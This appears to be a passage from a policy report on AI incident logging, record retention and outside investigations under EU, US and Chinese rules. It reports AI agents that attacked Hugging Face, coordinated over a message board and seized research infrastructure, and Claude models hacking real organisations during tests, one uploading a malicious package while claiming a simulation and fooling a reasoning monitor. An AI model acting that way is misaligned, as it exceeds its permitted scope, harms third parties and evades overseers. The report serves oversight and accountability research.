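- 15 days after becoming aware of any other serious incident

A provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the authorities.

Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate, but forbids it from altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has told the authorities. Without this restriction, a provider could replace a faulty model overnight and make a faithful replay impossible. The provider doesn't need permission to make changes once it has given notice, so an authority that wants the old version preserved has to act quickly.

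### What the draft standards add

Harmonised standards, the technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to supply much of the missing detail. Once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Providers may use another method, but they must then show that it works.

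The draft international standard ISO/IEC 24970 covers AI system logs, and the draft European standard EN 18229-1 connects such logs to Article 12. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, describes this as a deliberate division of labour, in which the international standard supplies the technical specification and the European one fits it to the Act.

Under the ISO/IEC draft, part of which appears in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the organisation chooses what to log according to risk rather than following one list of events for every system. The events that trigger logging fall into three groups: ordinary operation, such as a software error or an unusual input; automated monitoring, such as signs of an attack or a gradual drop in performance; and human oversight. The organisation must explain and justify its criteria for choosing events and the accuracy of its timestamps.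 It must also specify what the system does if the log runs out of memory.

According to the summary in VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from the German electrical engineering association, the draft requires log entries to describe errors and how the system handled them, including retries and fallbacks. In the case of the customer support agent whose order lookup failed, the log would show the refusal. The draft also covers who may read, write or delete logs.

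CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the May 2026 draft of EN 18229-1, includes in its definition of an event an expected change that does not occur. The missing consent check in the financial assistant's case could therefore count as an event, but the provider would still have to decide that it was relevant.

Under the same draft, if a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep logs until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it. In the case of the rejected job applicant, the provider could have to keep them well beyond six months if the lost job counts as irreversible harm.

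Its definition of traceability is narrower than an incident investigator would want. The logs must give a "sufficient account" of how the system was functioning for an authority or provider to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A system can pass both tests and still cause harm. For example, a credit-scoring system that was already biased when it was released would still match the released version.

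Neither standard is final. EN 18229-1 entered its enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies comment and vote, on 28 May 2026, and CEN plans to publish it on 30 May 2027. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by June 2026, but DIN, the German standards body, still listed it as a project in November. CEN has scheduled the European edition for June 2027.

The harmonised standards are well behind schedule. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures, including a small group to finish the six most delayed drafts, so that the key standards would be available by the end of 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard, on quality management.

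After a standard is published, the European Commission still has to decide whether to cite it, and in its *General FAQ* it commits to checking each standard against the Act first. If CEN keeps to its schedule, the Commission and the companies will have about six months between the publication of EN 18229-1 and when the Annex III rules apply.

### Whether "appropriate" is too vague

Critics of Article 12 can argue that a duty to provide "appropriate" traceability is unenforceable. For example, two companies might sell software for sorting job applications. One logs each application, the score, the software version and the reviewer's name. The other logs only when the software started and stopped, and any error codes. Both describe their logs as appropriate, and the second company has lower costs. To fine the second company, an authority would have to prove, probably in court and without a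 list of required fields, that the company was wrong to judge its logs appropriate. The draft standard EN 18229-1 also lets the provider decide the level of traceability.

Relying on standards also raises a legitimacy problem, because technical committees settle questions that legislators left open. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called on the Commission to make standard-setting more open.

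Defenders reply that fixed lists go out of date. The four fields for biometric identification were already in the Commission's proposal of April 2021. If legislators had written a similar list for every high-risk system that year, they would probably not have thought of tool calls, retrieved passages or the authority one agent delegates to another. According to the introduction to the ISO/IEC draft, developers often learn what they need to log only after a system is running.

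The reply is a good argument against a closed list, but legislators could still require a few basic fields for every high-risk system and leave the rest to the provider. Three such fields have stayed useful through decades of changes in software: the time, the version, and the person or account responsible. The biometric list omits the version, which was a mistake even by 2021 standards.

An open-ended duty is also easier to enforce if the provider has to write down why it chose to log certain events, as the ISO/IEC draft requires. An authority could then ask the second software company which entries would distinguish a biased model from a reviewer who ignored its scores. If there are none, the authority has specific grounds for finding the log inadequate. Until the standards are final, however, authorities will have to base such cases on the wording of Article 12 alone.

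### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which can be put to many different uses. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk, must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises them. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2026. The Commission can also demand documents and information, and can carry out its own evaluation of a model.

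The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes how to meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. European Parliament Research points out that, unlike a harmonised standard, the code does not give companies a presumption of conformity.

The Code's safety chapter requires signatories to report incidents and to document the chain of events, the model involved, the harm, and the evidence of the model's role. They must also analyse the root cause, including the outputs that led to the harm, the inputs that contributed to those outputs, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. They must keep the incident documentation for at least five years. These duties give signatories a strong practical reason to keep detailed logs, although the Code does not require them to log every conversation.

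The deadlines for a first report match those of Article 73, with an added five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights or a cyberattack. Updates are due at least every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how much depends on when the clock starts. Under the Code, it starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, so a five-day limit would have ended on 25 July, 12 days after Hugging Face had locked the agents out. Had OpenAI's staff understood the message board that responders noticed in June, the clock could have started much earlier. A deadline of this kind gives a company with poor records more time, because it takes longer to learn what its models did. (Most of the agents ran on an unreleased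 research model, so it is also debatable whether the Code covered their conduct.)

The Commission has begun to use its powers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. The same newsletter describes an open letter from civil-society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament, who object that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify providers' claims, such as those about computing power and test results. The objection also applies to incident reports, because a regulator that receives only a company's reconstruction of an incident cannot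 tell which log entries the company left out.

### California, New York, the White House and China

The main American measures require reports but few records. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer would need transcripts, and probably reasoning traces, to decide whether an incident meets that definition. But the report needs only a short, plain description, and the law imposes no general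 duty to keep the transcripts. When large developers redact the safety documents they publish, they must keep the unredacted versions for five years.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's approach but shortens the deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours after the developer determines that one occurred. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul then agreed to amendments that brought the law closer to California's. The law requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but it does not require them to log a system's operation.

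The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. It creates no statutory duty to keep logs and no legal power to demand them. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The accord could still affect logging, because an auditor who finds no usable record of a model's actions can report that as a weakness, and the standards could specify what to record.

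China requires both record-keeping and reporting. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires network operators, which include online AI services, to keep network logs for at least six months. Under the generative AI rules of 2023, a provider that finds people using its service for illegal activity must act against them, keep the relevant records and report to the authorities. Rules on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, let a provider supply content without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The provider must then log who received the content and keep the log for at least six months. Separate rules require major cybersecurity incidents to be reported within hours.

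These Chinese rules are more specific about retention than the American ones, but their main purpose is to trace users and content. A network log could show who used an agent and when, but lack the retrieved document or policy check that would explain the agent's action.

| Measure | Must companies keep records of a system's operation? | Must they report incidents? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, for at least six months | Yes, within 2 to 15 days |
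| EU Code of Practice | Incident documentation only, for at least five years | Yes, within 2 to 15 days, if they sign |
| California SB 53 | No general duty | Yes, within 15 days or 24 hours |
| New York RAISE Act | No general duty | Yes, within 72 hours, from January 2027 |
| White House Accord | No statutory duty | No statutory duty; outside auditors by 31 December 2026 |
| China | Yes, network logs for at least six months | Yes, for illegal use and cybersecurity incidents |

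### A harmful agent outside the high-risk list

The EU's duties to log and keep logs depend on what a system is for, which makes them hard to apply to a general-purpose agent. Suppose a home-care company in the EU uses such an agent to run errands for its clients. The agent reorders a client's heart medicine at twice the usual strength, and she ends up in hospital. The duties may not apply, because the agent's provider did not intend it for medical use and running errands is not among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III.

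Article 12 and the six-month minimum therefore do not apply. With OpenTelemetry's defaults, the company's log would not show which strength the agent had ordered. The pharmacy would have the order, but not the text that led the agent to place it.

Article 73 does not apply either. If the agent runs on a model with systemic risk, the model's provider must report serious incidents, and an injury that puts someone in hospital could well count as one. But the provider can't report an injury it doesn't know about, and the AI Act does not oblige the home-care company to inform the provider.

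Which authority can investigate depends on who built the agent. The Omnibus gives the AI Office exclusive supervision, with some exceptions, over systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the provider of the underlying model. For those systems, the AI Office can request information and inspect premises. The home-care company stays under national supervision. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act, it has four months to say what it intends to do or why it will not act. Unless a law protects the logs, they could be deleted during that time.

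The client may have a better route through the courts. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. If she can show that her claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective, unless the manufacturer rebuts this. Courts can also ease the burden of proof when a product's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect. The disclosure rule does not require anyone to create logs, but a manufacturer without them would have little evidence to defend itself with in such cases.

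The financial assistant is in a similar position, because Annex III covers credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance but not investment advice. Older financial law fills part of the gap. The EU's investment rules, known as MiFID II, require firms to keep records of their services and transactions, including electronic communications about client orders, for five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks. The regulator could obtain the order for Product Q and the messages with the client. But these rules predate AI agents and do not specifically require firms to record the full text the model received or which version of the model answered. The regulator could therefore establish what the firm sold but be unable to tell a corrupt document from a prompt injection.

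Legislators could close the gap by basing the logging duty on what an agent can do. The argument for this is that neither its developer nor its deployer can list every use in advance, since the same agent may buy both groceries and medicine. The objection is that millions of harmless assistants would have to store private conversations. A narrower rule could cover only actions with outside effects, such as payments, orders and deletions, along with the instruction and approval behind each one. Such a rule would have kept a record of the medicine's strength without keeping everything the client had said to the agent. The EU has not proposed one, but Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Act's Advisory Forum discussed AI agents as a possible subject for its advice.

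## What outside investigators and regulators can see

A regulator may have the legal power to demand logs, but most outside investigators see only what a company agrees to show them. The provider, the advisory firm and the regulator can investigate the same order for Product Q and reach different conclusions because each has different evidence.

### White-box, grey-box and black-box access

Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three kinds of access by the evidence an investigator can obtain:

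- White-box access covers the model and how it was made, including its weights, training data and training settings. A provider examining its own model has this.
- Grey-box access covers what surrounds the model, such as logs, system prompts, the retrieval store and tool calls, but not the weights or training data. Deployers usually have this.
- Black-box access covers only inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside, such as response times. Regulators often start here.

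A regulator that obtains the firm's logs moves from black-box to grey-box access. Some researchers use the terms differently. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses "grey-box access" to mean a partial view inside the model, such as the probabilities it assigns to tokens.

In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's hypothetical case, somebody turns out to have poisoned the fine-tuning data. The provider estimates which training examples most influenced the bad advice, finds the poisoned ones, and reports the cause with high confidence. The firm finds that the suspect document alone does not reproduce the advice and that its own policy checks ran as configured, so it reaches a conclusion with medium confidence. The provider has already updated the model, so the regulator can study only a surrogate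 built to imitate the original. The surrogate shows that the harmful behaviour was systematic, but not whether the cause was in the model or its input, so the regulator's confidence is low.

These grades reflect how much each party could examine, not how much others should believe its claims. The provider in this story admits a fault in its own model, but if it had instead reported that its training data was clean, neither the firm nor the regulator could have checked. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also warn that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate in large models, so even the provider has an indication rather than proof. The firm's finding is weaker than it sounds, because checks can run as configured and still be too lax, like the order limit in its sample record.

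### What to collect first

Forensic examiners collect the evidence that will disappear soonest before they turn to anything more durable. For an ordinary computer, they start with its working memory and finish with archived files. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a corresponding order of volatility for AI systems:

| Order | Evidence | When an investigator can still get it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accelerator memory | Almost never, unless someone set up a recording beforehand |
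| 2 | The full text the model received | Only if the scaffold or server saved it |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Only if someone was capturing them at the time |
| 4 | The host machine's memory | While the software is still running, though suitable tools are immature |
| 5 | Server logs | If logging was on and nobody has deleted them |
| 6 | The retrieval store | At any time, but its contents keep changing |
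| 7 | Records of the agent's actions, and its stored memory | If the scaffold kept them |
| 8 | Model weights | For as long as the provider keeps them |
| 9 | Training data and its history | Longest of all, but usually only from the original developer |

Suppose an examiner reaches the firm on 3 November, 20 days after the order. The contents of the chip's memory are gone, but the firm's scaffold saved the text the model received. The examiner should copy the server logs before their retention period ends, and then the retrieval store before somebody corrects document 417. The weights are less urgent, and the firm does not have them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun observe that the evidence that best explains an incident is often the hardest for the party first harmed by it to obtain.

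Their order suits investigators who can obtain the weights. For a regulator with black-box access, the model itself may be the most volatile evidence, because a provider can replace it overnight. The regulator should therefore send its test prompts and save the answers on the first day. Weights can also be preserved but unusable. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal research model behind most of the agents, and said that its own researchers could not use it either.

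### METR's six days at OpenAI

The investigation of that attack fits none of the three kinds of access. Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' full reasoning, which deployers seldom can, but they could not prompt the main model. Comparing investigations by their terms of access is more informative. These terms include who sets the scope, which records and models are open, how much time and computing the investigators get, and what the company can remove or block.

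OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI also set the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards had worked, and OpenAI's own investigation. It also excluded the days after 13 July, when agents took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. The investigators had no transcripts from those days, so they could not check whether agents had used their new access to alter earlier records.

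The investigators could ask OpenAI for more data and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers, but they could not search its systems themselves. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing available. The investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

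The original plan was for two days on site. For those days and the first return visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back a second time and supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators used the extra material to correct mistakes. For example, they had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a group project, and learned only on the last visit that it was an agent's name. OpenAI also raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

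METR took no payment apart from the free computing. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model had been trained and used. According to the published report, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

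### What METR had asked for

METR published its proposal for such investigations on 28 July 2026, the day before it reached the agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts and interview staff. It also wanted them to look for the training runs that had reinforced the behaviour and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, and suggested that a narrower first investigation could establish the basic facts sooner. The six-day investigation at OpenAI was of this narrower kind.

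In October, METR set out its approach to risk assessments, which covers what evaluators can tell the public. The terms of its assessment at Anthropic allowed METR to disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company for weeks or months while employed by another organisation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Outsiders have often had little time even for those tests. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In two longer exercises in 2026,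 each lasting three weeks, METR staff tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents, and found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), describes the terms. Six METR staff receive company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto a METR report, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

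In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives detailed terms and says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can request more access during the six-week pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people spend four months examining models during training, testing and internal use. Apollo may also publicly explain the limits of its work.

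| Term | METR at OpenAI, July–August | METR at Anthropic, from October | Transluce at OpenAI, from December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Seven agreed questions about one incident | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | OpenAI's internal alignment tests |
| Records and models | About 1,300 transcripts and the message board; no use of the main model | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors use | Selected tests, many transcripts and a handful of models, at least one of them internal |
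| People and time | Three people, six days | Six people | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the staff |
| Redaction | Any non-public information | Narrow categories fixed in advance | OpenAI can request it for any non-public information |
| Limits on publication | OpenAI's redactions | No veto | Nothing about internal-only models |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction in the table. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model, so the public might learn little about a similar case under Transluce's terms. But Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

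NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees, but welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that nobody had forced OpenAI to give them access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to broaden and deepen access after the pilot, in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

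### Inspecting records without copying them

Companies worry that evaluators will leak what they see or be hacked. The concern about hacking has some basis. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March, then probed its systems in May and tried to reach internal data through a connection left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. Such an attack would expose less if the evaluator never took the records away from the company.

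The simplest method is for investigators to work on site. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards from other industries, including document review rooms, escorts, accounts that expire automatically, and logs of which files a visitor opened. But working on site limits what investigators can check. Wijk and colleagues could not repeat some of their early experiments on the full set of transcripts during their last visit, and investigators who leave without the data cannot recheck it when a critic finds a possible mistake.

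With controlled queries, the records stay on the company's machines and investigators submit questions about them. A regulator could ask how many conversations in October recommended Product Q and which model version answered each one, without reading any of them. The answers can still reveal private facts. If an investigator asks how many clients bought the product, and then how many bought it excluding client 7731, the difference shows whether that client bought it. The system can block pairs of questions like this, but investigators cannot assume its answers are accurate if the company runs it.

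A secure enclave, a protected area of a processor, can let an investigator get an answer from a company's records without seeing the records themselves. The company and the investigator first inspect the program that will search the records. The enclave attests that it has loaded that program, decrypts the records inside the protected area, and releases only the agreed result. Zero-knowledge proofs let a company prove a statement about its data without showing the data to anyone. Charnock and colleagues think these tools must become more efficient before companies can rely on them for large computations.

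With staged disclosure, the investigator reads only what the case requires. The financial firm could begin by giving the regulator the root hash of its October log. It would then supply counts, which might show that Product Q was recommended in 600 conversations. The regulator could pick 60 of these at random and read them with the names removed, then ask for the complete records of the few that ended in a disputed order. The regulator could use the root hash to detect any conversation that the firm rewrote after learning which ones were chosen, and the broker's list of orders to help find omissions.

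### Whether a developer should be able to redact

The argument for allowing redaction has four premises:

1. Some details would do harm if anyone could read them. This is clearly true of a security flaw that nobody has repaired. It can also be true of technical data that look harmless, since Charnock and colleagues cite research that worked out a model's size and architecture from its token probabilities.
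2. The developer is best placed to recognise such details. This is usually right, but the developer is also best placed to recognise details that would embarrass it.
3. Readers can rely on the evaluator's conclusions without seeing all the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts this to the test. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers advance faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers had to trust METR's choice among them.
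4. Without a right to redact, developers would not let outsiders in. This is plausible while access is voluntary, but it loses force if a law requires access.

The case against starts from the purpose of an outside investigation, which is to let people check a company's account without having to trust the company. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that this matters especially for AI because the science of loss-of-control risk is so young. An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but calling a model's risk low is a judgement, and other researchers need the evidence to dispute it or to develop standards. Cotra was one of the three investigators at OpenAI and writes in a personal capacity.

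A company under investigation has a motive to remove damaging evidence, and readers cannot tell whether a redacted passage would have damaged the company or been dangerous to publish. Evaluators can reduce this problem by describing what is missing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions. It also partly disagrees with Anthropic, finding it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, so the right to redact did not prevent criticism. For an earlier review of the Claude Opus 4.6 risk report, METR (2026) read the unredacted original and assessed the scope of Anthropic's redactions and the reasons for them.

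An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from admitting investigators, and that this affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

The argument for redaction therefore justifies withholding particular details, but not leaving the final decision to the developer. A regulator, or someone else with no stake in the company, could read the full report and settle disputes. OpenAI's board committee is a weaker substitute because it is part of OpenAI's own governance. Some details only need to be delayed. A description of a security flaw becomes much less dangerous after the repair, so a fixed publication date would protect users without hiding the flaw for good. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin,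 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. A company could keep extending that time, so the date should be fixed in advance.

### When the logs are in three countries

Suppose the advisory firm is in Ireland, the model's provider is in the United States, and the transaction tool belongs to a vendor in Singapore. The vendor's log shows that the order for Product Q arrived with the entry "client consent: yes". The provider's log shows that the model's tool call contained nothing about consent. The firm's log contains only "order accepted".

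An investigator with only the vendor's log would suspect that the model had fabricated the client's consent, while one with only the provider's log would probably suspect that the tool had accepted an order without consent. It takes both logs to see that something between the model and the tool added the consent entry. The firm's scaffold is the obvious candidate.

The Irish regulator can compel the firm to cooperate, but it may need help from foreign authorities to obtain the other two logs. Financial regulators often help one another obtain trading records, and this help could cover the vendor. The provider is a harder case because it may not be a financial company. Data protection law may also restrict sending the client's records abroad. Dehghantanha and Homayoun find no standard procedure for providers to disclose evidence, and list custody across organisations among the least developed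 parts of the field.

The regulator's most urgent step is to ask all three companies to preserve their records, because one may delete its log while lawyers argue about access. Each company can also immediately send the regulator a hash of its log. After that, the regulator needs very little from abroad. It can ask the provider whether the tool call in step 7 of run 2291 contained a consent field, and the vendor what the matching order contained. Neither answer has to include the client's name or conversation.

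This works only if the companies can match their log entries, so the firm should have passed the run's identifier to both with each request. It should also have required them by contract to preserve logs after an incident and to answer questions from the firm's regulator. A firm that waits until after the incident has to negotiate these terms with two companies that might share the blame.

If the provider refuses to answer, the regulator can still establish that the vendor received a false statement of consent. It can also examine the scaffold's code. If that code adds "yes" to every order, the regulator can identify the scaffold as the source without the provider's log. If the firm has since replaced the code and kept no copy, the regulator cannot tell whether the false statement came from the model or the scaffold, and its report should name the missing log as the reason.

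## How much to keep, for how long, and at what cost

A log may be missing because the company never made one, or because it deleted the log on schedule before anyone knew of an incident. A company could avoid both problems by recording everything and keeping it forever, but it would hold millions of private conversations that no investigator will ever need. Record-keeping is proportionate when what investigators could learn justifies the expense and the risks to privacy and security, and no less intrusive rule would serve them nearly as well.

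The case for a legal duty to log comprehensively has three premises:

1. Investigators cannot find the causes of incidents without records.
2. Companies will record too little unless the law obliges them to record more.
3. The benefits of the extra records exceed their costs.

There is good evidence that investigators need records and that companies have reasons to keep too few. Whether the benefits of keeping records exceed the costs depends on the kind of record.

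### What Anthropic found in its old transcripts

Public databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports. Ezell and colleagues note that these reports usually omit sensitive details such as the agent's reasoning trace, which could help explain how a prompt injection succeeded. Companies' searches of their own archives in 2026 provide better evidence for the value of records.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems. An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests. The prompts said that Claude had no internet access, but a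 misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one incident, which involved four runs, Claude attacked a company that shared its name with the exercise's fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic initially managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

In August, while assembling material for METR, Anthropic came across transcripts that the search had missed and found a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2 percent. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents but no others of similar severity.

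Anthropic says only that one incident happened in January and the earliest of the other three in April. Those months are enough to work out which retention periods would have hidden the incidents.

| If Anthropic had deleted transcripts after | April incident, found on 24 July | January incident, found in August |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Lost | Lost |
| 90 days | Lost, unless it happened in the last days of April | Lost |
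| 180 days | Kept | Lost |
| One year | Kept | Kept |

The fourth incident happened no later than 31 January and Anthropic found it no earlier than 1 August, at least 182 days later. A company that kept its transcripts for 180 days would already have deleted this one. METR (2026) also scanned its own evaluations and, as of 31 August, had no evidence that its agents had hacked anyone. The evidence that short retention would have hidden real incidents therefore comes from Anthropic's search, not METR's.

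Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces its customers' later disclosures to the same underlying issue. Any customer that had already deleted its transcripts would have had trouble checking whether the issue had affected it.

Live monitoring could make old transcripts less important by letting companies catch such incidents as they happen. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in these incidents. But a different monitor, which reads reasoning traces afterwards, would have missed the most worrying one. In that incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly claiming to be in a simulation, and the monitor accepted its reasoning.

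Full transcripts also let a company correct its first explanation of an incident. In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, because Claude appeared to believe that its targets were simulated. Researchers then reran Mythos 5 from points in its transcript with clearer evidence that the targets were real, and it usually carried on. Anthropic now considers Claude's reasoning biased and regrets making such strong claims about the model's beliefs. The company could not have run this test if it had kept only a summary of each incident.

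Another objection is that even good records may not reveal a cause. Anthropic examined its models and training data back to the Claude 4 series and found no definitive source of the biased reasoning. Investigators still need records for many incidents.

Anthropic generally stores the transcripts of its benchmark tests. These contain far less private information than customers' conversations, so a company can keep them for years with little risk to anyone's privacy.

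### Retention periods and zero data retention

Providers often delete customers' conversations much sooner. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) lists the company's standard retention periods, which apply unless the law requires OpenAI to keep the data longer.

| OpenAI service | What happens to conversations |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | OpenAI permanently deletes a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it |
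| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The customer's administrators set the period; deleted chats disappear within 30 days |
| API, for companies building their own products | OpenAI removes inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days |
| API with zero data retention | OpenAI never logs inputs or outputs |

Retention periods vary by provider and by users' choices. In August 2025, Anthropic extended retention to five years for consumers who let it train on their chats and kept it at 30 days for those who did not.

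Suppose the financial assistant's provider deletes its logs after 30 days. An examiner who arrives on 3 November can still get the provider's copy of the 14 October order, but not of any bad advice from September. With zero data retention, the provider would have neither. The text would then exist only in the firm's own log, and if the firm used OpenTelemetry's defaults, it would not be there either.

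Zero data retention protects privacy, since nobody can steal or demand a conversation that the provider never stored. But it prevents the provider from searching old conversations for an attack that it has only just learned to recognise. A customer who chooses zero data retention for an agent that can spend money or change files should therefore keep its own records of what the agent does.

Companies have several reasons to keep fewer records than investigators would want. The company pays for the records, while much of the benefit goes to victims of an incident, and to regulators and competitors who learn from it. Records can also help people who sue the company, and customers may prefer a provider that stores less of their data. When a court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that it would normally have deleted, the programmer Simon Willison called this a "massive competitive disadvantage" because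 paying customers might switch to providers the order didn't cover. A retention requirement that applied to every provider would remove that disadvantage.

Companies keep some records voluntarily, as Anthropic's archive shows, but they choose them mainly for their use in engineering. An engineer improving a model needs many test transcripts but has little need to know who approved a particular customer's payment.

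### The ChatGPT logs in The New York Times v. OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train models. The case is now part of a group of 16 copyright lawsuits, according to The National Law Review (2026). The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to find users who had obtained their articles through the chatbot.

In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as most API customers, and it included chats that users had deleted themselves. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers with zero data retention. OpenAI stored the chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

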